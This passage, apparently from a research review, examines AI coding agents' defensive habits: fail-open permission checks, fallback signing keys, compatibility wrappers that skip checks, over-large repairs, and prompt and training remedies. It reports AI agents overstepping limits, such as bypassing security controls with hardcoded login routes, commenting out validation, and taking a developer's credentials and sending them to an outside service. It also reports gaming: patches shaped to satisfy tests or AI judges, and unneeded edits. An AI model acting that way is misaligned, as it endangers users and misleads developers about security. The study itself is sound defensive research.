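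As of December 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment by Shukla and colleagues on a model released in 2026. The closest studies change the type of code, the feedback or the number of rounds, and several find that repetition helps.

Agyekum and Santos (2026) call *Does Fixing Break Security?* a conceptual replication, but it used older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. The models wrote configuration files for cloud services, then had up to five rounds to fix the errors that automatic checkers listed after each round. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, a security check that had passed in one round failed in the next. Most of these cases are ambiguous, because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration and pass for some but fail for others. Counting only clear changes from pass to fail lowers the rate to 3.3%.

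Over the same rounds, the average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% by the third round and then barely changed. In rounds where a check went from pass to fail, the model changed 140.1 lines on average, compared with 53.8 in other rounds. Agyekum and Santos attribute 79.0% of the rounds with a new failure to restructuring, in which the model lost security settings as it added, removed or renamed whole blocks. Chen and colleagues' examples also involve lost protection.

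The models in that study also received an outside report on what was wrong, which GPT-4o didn't have in the first experiment. Kadam describes another ten-round loop that kept a revision only if its combined score for tests and analyser warnings didn't fall. The share of programs with security warnings from Bandit, an analyser for Python, dropped from 45.05% to 13.41%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%. This is nearly the opposite of what Shukla and colleagues found over the same number of rounds. But Kadam warns that relying on static analysers alone overestimates security by a factor of 7 to 21.

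The kind of feedback matters a great deal, as Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed with GPT-5.4-mini in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. The model had five rounds to repair its solutions to security-critical tasks. Each version of the experiment used a different source to assess the code and provide feedback on what to fix. Hidden tests then measured whether the programs both worked and resisted attack.

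| Source of feedback | Improvement it reported | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run against the program, with a check of what happened | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Static analyser (CodeQL) | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| AI judge reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
| Security tests written by an AI model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With the AI judge, the programs gained 16 points on the judge's security score but did no better on the hidden tests. One would expect this pattern if a model learned to satisfy a reader instead of removing the risk. The scores don't show what the model changed, though, so the edits may or may not have been surplus checks.

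Le and colleagues also found, in a separate test, that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about half of the secure cases when it judged source code. A coding model that gets this kind of feedback in such a loop will often have to "fix" code that has nothing wrong with it, and adding another needless guard is an easy way to do so.

A fixed list of requirements may work better than an open-ended request. Singh and colleagues gave NIST's authentication guidelines to the tools and asked them to list which ones their code already met, then add the rest. This single round of revision gave the best results in their study, while the word "secure" alone gave modest and inconsistent gains. Their score counts how many recommended controls are present, so it favours a method that adds controls, although they also tested for weaknesses by attacking the finished programs. One round can't show what would happen after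 ten.

Asking for security once also seems to help. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had a coding agent build six web applications twice, once with a list of security requirements and once without. The versions built with the list had 24 confirmed security problems in total, compared with 51 for the others. The agent built each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

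*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found that at most 2.9% of extra revision rounds lowered the quality of the code, and concluded that repeated revision is more wasteful than dangerous. It still recommends stopping as soon as the code passes its checks, because an agent told to keep improving can spoil a correct solution. The 2.9% figure covers quality in general, and it applies to a single round. If each round independently had a 2.9% chance of lowering quality, about a quarter of ten-round chains would contain at least one round that did.

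Flaws from one round can also influence later work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. They could identify the flaw in at least 64.2% of cases but copied the pattern anyway, often citing the existing style as a reason. Repairing a flaw also doesn't seem to do much to prevent similar ones later. In *PRECEPT* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code fixed 85.7% of the flaws that researchers showed them. On a later task, they made the same kind of mistake in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier flaw.

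### Repairs that block one route

The best evidence of misplaced guards in 2026 models comes from a study in which models repaired known vulnerabilities rather than making open-ended improvements. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 6,080 patches by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for six recent flaws in widely used software. Only 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without side effects. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behavior in other ways, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

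More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile, because they blocked the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One flaw, in the Spring AI framework, let hostile input reach a component that would execute it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted version, which would have been a proper repair. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes "fragile guard code that satisfied tests" without addressing the root cause.

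These success rates probably understate what the models can do in good conditions, because the researchers chose flaws that needed complicated repairs and deliberately gave the models wrong information in some runs. With only correct information, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%. AI models did most of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

A guard of this kind stops the attack it was written to block, so it isn't purely performative. But a developer who tests the patch with only that attack will see the attack fail and may conclude that the vulnerability is gone.

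## Fallbacks, default secrets and compatibility wrappers as security holes

Code meant to keep a program running can make it less secure, whereas a guard that blocks only one attack at least leaves the program no weaker than before. A permission check may let everyone through when it breaks. A program may use a guessable secret if nobody has set a real one. An old interface kept for older programs may skip a check that its replacement makes.

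Human programmers made all these mistakes long before AI models wrote code. There is little evidence that models make them more often, or that attackers have exploited the AI-written ones.

### Permission checks that fail open

A permission check can break for ordinary reasons, such as a database going offline or another service taking too long to answer. If the system then grants access, it fails open. If it refuses, it fails closed. This invented function decides whether someone may read a medical record:

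```python
def may_read(user, record):
    try:
        return permissions.allows(user, record)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Permission check unavailable; continuing")
        return True
```

While the permission service is down, every user can read every record. The repaired version refuses:

```python
def may_read(user, record):
    try:
        return permissions.allows(user, record)
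    except ConnectionError:
        log.error("Permission service unreachable; access refused")
        return False
```

It also catches fewer exceptions, so a mistake such as misspelling `allows` causes a crash instead of giving everyone permanent access. Removing the `try` block would also be safe, as long as no code further up the call stack catches the exception and carries on.

MITRE's *CWE-636* defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary, such as the weakest encryption or the most permissive access rules. According to MITRE, designers usually do this to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. MITRE recommends that a program that has to fail should fail closed instead.

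A system should sometimes allow access when part of it fails. A fire door should unlock when the power goes out, and a hospital that locks doctors out of records during an outage could harm a patient. One compromise is an emergency override that logs who used it and why. But somebody who knows the consequences has to choose whether to allow access, and a model working on a single function usually doesn't have that information.

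Attackers can sometimes cause the failure on purpose, so a programmer who thinks of it as a rare accident will underestimate the risk. MITRE gives the example of a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start sending every message to every machine, and an eavesdropper on the network can overflow the table deliberately.

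### Failing open in real software

GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 129 flaws under this heading. The count is rough, since it includes a withdrawn duplicate and a memory problem in HashiCorp Vault that seems to have nothing to do with failing open. These five are clearer cases:

| Software | What failed or was missing | What the program did | Severity |
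|---|---|---|---|
| Craft CMS, a website manager (September 2026) | The connection to its database | Assumed that nobody had installed it yet, and offered its set-up functions to anonymous visitors | High |
| OpenClaw, an AI agent (April 2026) | A security scan of a new plugin | Allowed the installation anyway | Low |
| OpenClaw (July 2026) | The channel type of a chat message | Handled the message without applying the policy for direct messages | Moderate |
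| Grav Flex-Objects, an add-on for a website manager (July 2026) | Permission settings for a directory | Let users with only basic access read, change and delete its contents | Low |
| Frontend Admin, a WordPress plugin (May 2024) | The server's encryption extension | Left its forms open to tampering, including those that create administrators | Critical |

The Craft CMS flaw, which could expose passwords and keys, is the same kind of mistake as the price function that returned zero. The flaw's severity is high even though it gives an attacker no way to cause the outage. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the plugin flaw low partly because the person installing the plugin could see that the scan had failed.

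The GCVE entries for these flaws don't record whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, and they describe weaknesses rather than break-ins.

### OWASP's new category

In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, in tenth place. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) says the category covers applications that don't prevent an unusual situation, don't notice it, or respond to it badly or not at all. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* gives failing open as an example and failing closed as the remedy.

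The category is much broader than failing open, though. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, which follows OWASP's release candidate of November 2025, lists 24 weaknesses. They include catching exceptions too broadly and detecting an error without acting on it, both habits that programmers complain about in AI code. But they also include the opposite mistakes, such as leaving an exception uncaught or ignoring a return value. The list also covers division by zero and error messages that reveal sensitive information. A high count in this category could therefore mean that a program catches errors too broadly or that it hardly handles them.

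The best figures for AI-written software have this problem. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 live web applications that were at least 90% AI-written. Coding agents searched first and produced 11,150 raw reports, with many duplicates. After automated filtering, two of the researchers reviewed every remaining candidate and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

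Of these, 41 (3.5%) were mishandled exceptional conditions, and they affected 16% of the applications. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing that 16% directly with OWASP's incidence figure for the category, 2.95%, because the scope and detection methods differ. They also had no control group of human-written applications.

The 41 flaws were also milder than most, since none was critical and only eight (about 20%) were high severity, whereas 66% of all the vulnerabilities were high or critical. Broken access control, which mostly meant missing or incomplete permission checks, accounted for 339 vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. In this sample, missing permission checks were far more common than checks that mishandled their own errors. However, the 41 may leave out some cases of failing open, because each flaw went into only one category and a permission check that fails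 open could also count as broken access control.

### How AI-written code comes to fail open

Deng and colleagues describe a case in which error handling hid a security failure. An agent had written code to encrypt stored secrets with `crypto.createCipherGCM`, a function that does not exist in that library, so the call fails. The error handling around it lets the application continue to store secrets without effective encryption. If the exception had surfaced, the first attempt to save a secret would have failed visibly, and somebody would probably have fixed the code.

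This was one of only 13 flaws that the researchers attributed to invented technical details. More often, in 100 cases (8.4%), an agent removed a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control, and 77% of the resulting flaws were of high or critical severity. In one application, the login service was returning an error, so an agent added a second login route with its own built-in credentials.

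Deng and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Terra redo nine of the tasks that had led to such repairs, three times each. The vulnerability came back in 13 of the 27 runs (48.1%), the highest rate for any of the seven causes they tested. They chose tasks on which an earlier agent had made the mistake, so the rate on ordinary tasks is presumably much lower.

Users have reported similar cases. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues filed on the public pages of 13 AI coding systems and confirmed 547 as safety failures. In 13 of these, an agent masked a warning, an error or a failing test. One agent silenced a type error by commenting out the validation code that raised it and left a note to restore the code later.

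These examples fit the explanation based on tests better than the one based on readers. Suppose an agent is working on a machine where the permission service isn't running. Every check raises an exception, so a test that opens a record fails if the code fails closed. Changing `False` to `True` makes the test pass. A model trained on tests like this could learn to fail open even if nobody read its code. But an agent could also find this shortcut on its own while trying to finish a task, so the examples don't show that training caused the habit.

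Access can also depend on a default when nothing raises an exception. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a model writes access rules in Rego, a policy language. When the model wrote each policy in one attempt, it made mistakes in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action. A typical mistake was to leave out the rule that denies the action. The policy then returns no decision, so access depends on the default in the program that enforces it. If that program blocks only on an explicit "deny", it allows the action.

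*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which reasonable engineering decisions, including one to keep a service partly working during a failure, granted more access than intended. No attacker was involved. All the repairs made the system fail closed at the boundary.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to show that AI-written code fails open more often than human code. CodeRabbit's higher count of error-handling gaps in AI pull requests doesn't settle the question, because an uncaught exception usually stops the request, which is a crude way of failing closed.

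Investigators have not traced any well-documented break-in to an AI-written check failing open. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech project that had linked 74 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. That total includes vulnerabilities of all kinds and doesn't show whether anyone exploited them.

### Why a guessable key defeats login tokens

Many websites give the browser a token after the user logs in. The token is a short piece of text with the user's identity and often their role, such as customer or administrator. The server adds a signature so that it can recognise its own tokens later. In simplified form, the signature is

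$$s = \mathrm{MAC}(k, m)$$

where *m* is the content of the token, *k* is a secret key, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. With each later request, the browser sends back *m* and *s*. The server computes the signature again and accepts the token if the two match. In a typical design it doesn't ask for the password again, and it trusts whatever role the token contains.

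All of this depends on keeping the key *k* secret, because anyone who knows it can produce a valid signature for any content, including a token that names them as an administrator. Strong passwords don't prevent this, because the impostor never has to log in.

Programs normally read the key from a setting outside the source code, so that each installation has its own. There are two common ways to get this wrong:

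```python
# Hardcoded: every installation uses the same key
key = "supersecretkey"

# Fallback: the same key, but only if nobody has set a real one
key = os.environ.get("SIGNING_KEY", "supersecretkey")

# Repaired: the program stops if the setting is missing
key = os.environ["SIGNING_KEY"]
```

A hardcoded key is insecure in every environment, and a reviewer who sees the line can tell. A fallback key, which the program uses only when no other key is set, is harder to catch. The program works correctly on the laptop of a developer who has set a key, and seems to work on a server where someone has forgotten the setting or misspelled its name. Users can log in, the tests pass, and nothing in the program's behaviour shows that its tokens are insecure.

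The third line makes the program fail at start-up if the setting is missing, when the person who can fix it is probably watching. It doesn't stop somebody from setting the key to "supersecretkey", so a careful program also rejects short or well-known keys. A site that has been running with a guessable key needs a new random one, which invalidates all existing tokens and forces everyone to log in again.

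### Invicti's 20,656 generated applications

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) has the largest published count of such secrets. The security company used models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 20,656 web applications, and did not edit the code. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. The instructions asked for production-ready applications, so they gave no reason to use a placeholder.

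Invicti didn't publish how many of the 1,182 were true fallbacks. It found built-in secrets in both source files and configuration files, and called them all "hardcoded". In its main example, a restaurant ordering application by GPT-5, a configuration file sets the signing key to "supersecretjwt", that model's most common secret. As described, this is a hardcoded value, not a fallback. Some of the other strings may have been passwords for something else, or sample values that a developer was supposed to replace. But the 5.7% covers only one string, and each model used several secrets repeatedly, so the share of applications with some predictable secret could be higher.

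The restaurant application shows how little a reviewer can learn from one file. Invicti praises the code that updates orders. That code validates its input, keeps the input separate from the database command and requires the user to be an administrator. But the application identifies administrators by a token that anyone with the guessable key could forge.

Invicti blames the training data, which contains many examples of hardcoded secrets. This is plausible, since several models produced "supersecretkey", which looks like a tutorial placeholder. But the company didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for why models trained on much the same public code each repeat their own set of secrets.

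The company sells a scanner that tests running applications, and it added checks for these secrets because of the research, so it benefits if customers worry about them. It also reported less alarming findings. It ran several static analysers over the applications, checked a few dozen of the most serious alerts by hand, and found that only a handful were real. That finding isn't quite against its own interest, because the scanner it promotes in the article works differently. The company also judged code from recent models, especially the larger ones, to be much more secure than code from early coding assistants, with far fewer of the classic flaws than it had expected.

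Smaller studies have also found hardcoded secrets in AI-written code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) scanned seven early-stage applications, and these secrets were among the prominent problems. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 72 vulnerabilities (6.1%) arose because the agent left a security step to the user, such as replacing a default password, and the user didn't do it.

The same audit includes an unusually clear example of performative caution. A function named `securelyStoreTokens` passed login tokens through a function named `encrypt`, which only converted them to base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A comment in the code described this as insecure encryption for a quick demo, but someone who read only the function names would think the tokens were safe.

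None of these studies compared AI code with human code, so they don't show that models use guessable secrets more often than people do. Even if the rates are the same, the secrets that models choose might be more dangerous, because one popular model may give thousands of users the same few, while thousands of careless programmers will choose many different ones.

No public report seems to trace a break-in to a default secret that a model invented. Invicti generated the applications in its study for research, so they had no real users.

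### Compatibility wrappers that skip the new check

A compatibility wrapper that only passes a call on under a new name is harmless. The danger comes when the new version is stricter than the old one and the wrapper has to get around the difference. In this invented example, a shop has changed its code so that customers can see only their own orders:

```python
def get_order(order_id, user, check_owner=True):
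    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if check_owner and order.owner != user:
        raise NotAllowed()
    return order

def fetch_order(order_id):      # old name, for older callers
    return get_order(order_id, user=None, check_owner=False)
```

The old function never received the user's name, so the wrapper can't check whether the user owns the order. To keep the wrapper working, the programmer added a switch that turns the check off. Any page that still calls `fetch_order` will show any order to any user, and new code can also use the switch.

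If all the callers are in the same project, the fix is to update them and then delete the wrapper and the switch. If other companies' programs rely on the old function, the shop can set a date for its removal and require those programs to identify the user in the meantime. Some of them may break, which is why old interfaces survive for so long.

### POODLE and the browsers that tried again

A well-known case in human-written software is POODLE, a flaw that Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google made public in October 2014. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website are supposed to agree on the newest encryption protocol that both support. Some faulty servers broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise, instead of proposing an older one. Browser makers therefore made browsers try again with an older version, and if necessary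 with SSL 3.0, which dated from 1996.

The browser retried with an older protocol version when a connection failed, whatever the cause. An attacker who controlled the network, for example through a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot, could therefore interrupt the newer attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, even if the website supported a much more secure version. A weakness in SSL 3.0's encryption then allowed the attacker to recover small pieces of protected data, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

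The lasting fix was to turn off SSL 3.0 in browsers and on servers. A milder fix was to have the browser mark a second attempt as a retry. A server that supports a newer version can then recognise that the fallback is unnecessary and refuse the connection.

Browser makers added this fallback because faulty servers existed and users wanted to reach them, so it wasn't performative at the time. But an attacker could imitate the failure it handled at will. MITRE mentions a similar flaw from 2005, in which a program inadvertently disabled a verification step and could end up using a weaker protocol.

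### AI agents and old interfaces

The AI cases are less dramatic. In the collection by Al Hasan and Biswas, one user complained that an agent had made a deployment script needlessly complicated. It had added "deprecated legacy wrappers" when it could simply have changed the function that was already there. The paper classes this as architectural degradation, which covers 25 of the 547 incidents (4.6%). That category also includes other design flaws and unnecessary abstractions, so the number of wrapper incidents is unknown. The paper treats the category as a maintainability problem and mentions no security consequence in the wrapper case.

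Complaints don't reliably show how common needless wrappers are, because users report what annoys or harms them, and a wrapper that works may go unnoticed for years. ParanoiaEval tested for needless wrappers directly, but in only three of its tasks.

Deng and colleagues found much more evidence of a related mistake, in which an agent adds a protection to one part of a program but not to the others that need it. This accounted for 110 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (9.3%), and about two-thirds of those 110 were of high or critical severity. In one application, an agent wrote a check for a secret access key and applied it to a new group of routes, but 11 older routes stayed open without it. The agent had left the older routes alone rather than writing a wrapper to preserve them, but as in the shop example, the old way in still worked without the new check.

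Models can also build on other people's outdated code. A deprecated interface is one that its maintainers advise against using, often because they have stopped fixing it. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave four models 439,138 prompts, generated mainly from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. The models often suggested outdated outside components, including some that their owners had deprecated or removed. This probably happens because models are trained on a snapshot of the web that lacks later changes, rather than because they are too cautious.

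A deprecated component still installs and runs, so its bugs can stay in the program for good, whereas a removed one mostly causes broken features, which a developer will notice. Li and Gao also describe a risk from a compatibility feature of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. When a project's owner changes their account name, GitHub forwards requests from the old address to the new one. The old name may then become available, and if somebody else registers it, programs that still use the old address may load that person's code. Developers can avoid this by updating the address, or by using a tool that checks a component's status before they accept the model's suggestion.

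The four models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier. Agents in late 2026 can look up whether a package is still maintained, but they may not do so. None of the 547 incidents collected by Al Hasan and Biswas involved a deprecated, unmaintained or vulnerable library. This is only weak evidence that the problem has faded, because such a library usually works well enough that nobody files a complaint.

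The study by Ebrahimi and colleagues comes closest to comparing models with people. It suggests that models are more reluctant than people to delete old code, at least when fixing bugs. But the researchers didn't test whether the code left in place was insecure, and no study seems to have compared how often models and people write wrappers that skip a security check.

No published break-in appears to have started with an AI-written wrapper. Al Hasan and Biswas list a breach among the consequences of 101 incidents, but the case they describe in most detail has a different cause. An agent trying to get past an authorisation error searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some and sent them to an outside service.

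## Attempts to fix it: instructions, rewards and training

The simplest way to stop a model from writing needless fallbacks is to tell it not to. Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest wording for this, usually for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Changing a model's training takes much more work, but it could reduce needless fallbacks for every user, including those who have never noticed them. Researchers have tested both approaches, but they have mostly measured the size of a model's edits rather than the checks and handlers in them.

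### Two companies' rules for error handling

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic's sample instructions for fixing this also cover error handling, which isn't on that list: "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." They tell the model to trust internal code and to validate data only at system boundaries, such as user input and outside services.

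OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older coding model, includes a complete system prompt that forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", presumably ones whose output looks like a normal result. The model must pass errors on or make them visible.

The two rules target different code. This invented function adds tax to an order:

```python
def order_total(order, connection):
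    if order is None:             # every caller passes an order
        raise ValueError("order is missing")
    try:
        rate = tax_rate(connection, order.country)
    except Exception:
        rate = 0
    return order.subtotal * (1 + rate)
```

Anthropic's rule removes the check on `order`, because the program never calls the function without one. It doesn't clearly remove the fallback to a tax rate of 0, since databases do go down. OpenAI's rule forbids that fallback, which catches every kind of exception and returns a plausible total with no tax in it. But it allows the check on `order`, which reports its error openly. A model that followed both rules would write one line:

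```python
def order_total(order, connection):
    return order.subtotal * (1 + tax_rate(connection, order.country))
```

The fallback does more damage than the check, so OpenAI's rule matters more here. It is also easier to follow, because a model can recognise a broad handler by reading only the function that contains it. To apply Anthropic's rule, the model has to open other files to find out whether any caller could pass an empty order. Another sample prompt in Anthropic's guide tells the model to read the relevant files before it answers, which should help.

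Other instructions can encourage the opposite. In a separate prompt for models that focus too heavily on passing tests, Anthropic asks for a solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable". A developer who uses both prompts is asking for code that is easy to extend but ignores hypothetical future requirements.

These texts show that both companies know about the habit and want less of it. They reveal little about its cause, because a company would write much the same rule whether the habit came from graders that favor visible care, tests that penalize crashes, or tutorials. OpenAI says it tuned its prompt on internal evaluations of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and "bias for action", but doesn't report the effect of its error-handling rule. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can focus too much on tests, which fits the test-based explanation, but doesn't connect this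 with fallbacks.

### Guidance for newer Claude models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* keeps the rule about impossible cases and extends it to feature flags (switches that turn new behaviour on or off) and backwards-compatibility shims (another name for compatibility wrappers).

Much of the later advice concerns other kinds of excess. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions that tell the model to verify its work, because Opus 5 already does this and the reminders make it check too much. Anthropic reports that deleting these instructions saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The advice fits ParanoiaEval, where Opus 5 had by far the highest rate of unneeded precautions, but it is about the agent repeatedly checking its work, not about checks in the finished code.

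Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model that sometimes fixes nearby code, extends behaviour the task didn't mention, or commits more test files than a change needs. Anthropic provides a sample instruction for the model to report what it finds and leave the code alone. Anthropic says that with this instruction, unrequested additions and committed test code fall "substantially", with no measurable change in task success. It doesn't give figures or say how many of the additions were defensive.

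The guide to the next model, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section on keeping caution from accumulating in agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. It too concerns how agents behave rather than the code they write. The guide also covers coding agents that report nearby problems without fixing them, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint about Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have overcorrected in training, or developers may have kept using old instructions with a model that no longer needed them.

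Anthropic also now relies less on fixed rules. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar writes that the company deleted over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted rule was to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some complicated code and could conflict with users' requests. The new instruction is to write code that reads like the code around it.

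Shihipar's examples cover comments, planning documents and tool descriptions, but not error handling. If the evaluations mostly ran tests, they would also have missed an increase in needless guards, since nearly all ParanoiaEval runs with violations passed their tests. Matching the surrounding code is good advice only when that code is sound, because *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents copy insecure patterns too.

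### Asking a model to keep the original code

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured the effect of a short instruction much more precisely. They introduced one or two small bugs, such as an altered comparison, into each of 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests. Because they had made the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest repair for each function. That repair changed only a single token in half the tasks, and never more than two lines.

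Let *C* be the broken function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the right repair replaces one of them, which is a distance of 0.01. If a model makes that repair and also adds 100 tokens of input validation, the distance is 101/200, or 0.505, and the excess is 0.495. A repair no larger than necessary has an excess of 0.

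In one task, a function had an off-by-one error that needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 added 60 lines that validated the input, converted data types, masked missing numbers and resampled a curve. Both versions passed the same five tests. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting repaired 82.3% of the functions. Its average excess was 0.299, more than four times the average for Claude Opus 4.7.

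The researchers then repeated the request with an added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model configurations, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the complexity added by the repairs fell by 26.6%. GPT-5.5's excess dropped to 0.159. The share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the instruction did not worsen test results on these tasks and probably improved them slightly.

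Zhu and colleagues examined 530 repairs by five leading models. All the repairs passed the tests but had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 devised categories for the repairs and applied them, and five other models mostly agreed with its labels. It labelled 64.2% of the repairs as containing defensive code, meaning broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% as solving the task afresh instead of patching the code. A repair could fall into both categories.

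The 64.2% figure covers only the most bloated repairs, so it isn't the rate at which models add needless checks. Nobody judged each check separately. A person audited 100 large repairs, and of those with a clear verdict, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits. The rest were valid alternative fixes.

Errors in slicing, where a program takes part of a list or a text, produced the largest excess of any kind of bug (0.353), although models repaired 87.4% of them. Zhu and colleagues think that a small slip in a slice can look like evidence of missing preconditions, so the model treats the whole function as unreliable. This is similar to the explanation that models add checks because they lack information about what the surrounding code guarantees. But the clause about keeping the original code gave the models no new facts about callers or inputs, and the excess still fell by a third, so a lack of information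 can't be the whole explanation.

Extra reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others. Larger models didn't consistently show less of it. In one family, the average excess was 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### When the right change is no change

A bug report can be out of date, in which case the code needs no repair. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this situation with a benchmark called FixedBench. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human developer's repair in advance, and gave agents the original bug report. An agent succeeded if it left the program's code unchanged, though it could still add tests, comments or documentation.

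Five models from 2026 or shortly before made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the repair was the latest entry in the project's history and the agents could run the tests. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
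| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The agents improved only when the instructions told them to reproduce the bug and also presented "nothing to fix" as an acceptable result. An analysis of Sonnet 4.6's runs supports this. When told to reproduce and fix the bug, the model recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone, compared with 81.0% when the instruction allowed it to stop. Yet it changed the code far more often under the first instruction.

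Gloaguen and colleagues infer that the models have learned to equate success with producing a patch, because most training tasks require one. They didn't train a model to test this. If they are right, graders would still be causing the habit, but by rewarding action rather than the appearance of care.

In 47.1% of Sonnet 4.6's runs with unneeded changes, an AI judge found at least one edit that didn't meaningfully alter what the program does. Such edits resemble performative caution, but they weren't necessarily defensive. The judge was also readier than human annotators to label an edit as having no meaningful effect.

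OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex may make this problem worse. It instructs the model to end every run with a concrete edit, or with an explicit obstacle and a question for the user, neither of which is needed when a bug report is out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test that prompt, but their own instruction to edit the code cut GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by 24 percentage points.

The instruction that worked best, which allowed models to stop, had a serious side effect. In 150 further tasks, the researchers applied a weaker model's faulty repair, so the code looked fixed but wasn't. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left this code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instruction, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The instruction did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

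So the instruction partly made the agents better at recognising finished work and partly made them more passive. Passivity is dangerous when a security flaw has been only partly patched, and the 1Password study found that models often write incomplete patches.

### Training a model to make smaller edits

An instruction works only if somebody includes it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried to train the preference into Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They put between one and ten bugs, of the same types as before, into each of 4,141 programs and compared four kinds of training:

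- Supervised fine-tuning: the model imitates the known smallest repair.
- Fine-tuning on its own work: the model makes eight attempts and imitates the three smallest that pass the tests.
- Preference training: the model learns to favour its smallest passing attempt over its largest.
- Reinforcement learning: the model makes 16 attempts and receives a score for each.

In the reinforcement learning, the score for a repair was

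$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if it passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where *E* is the excess defined above. The researchers tested the results on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
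|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own work | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

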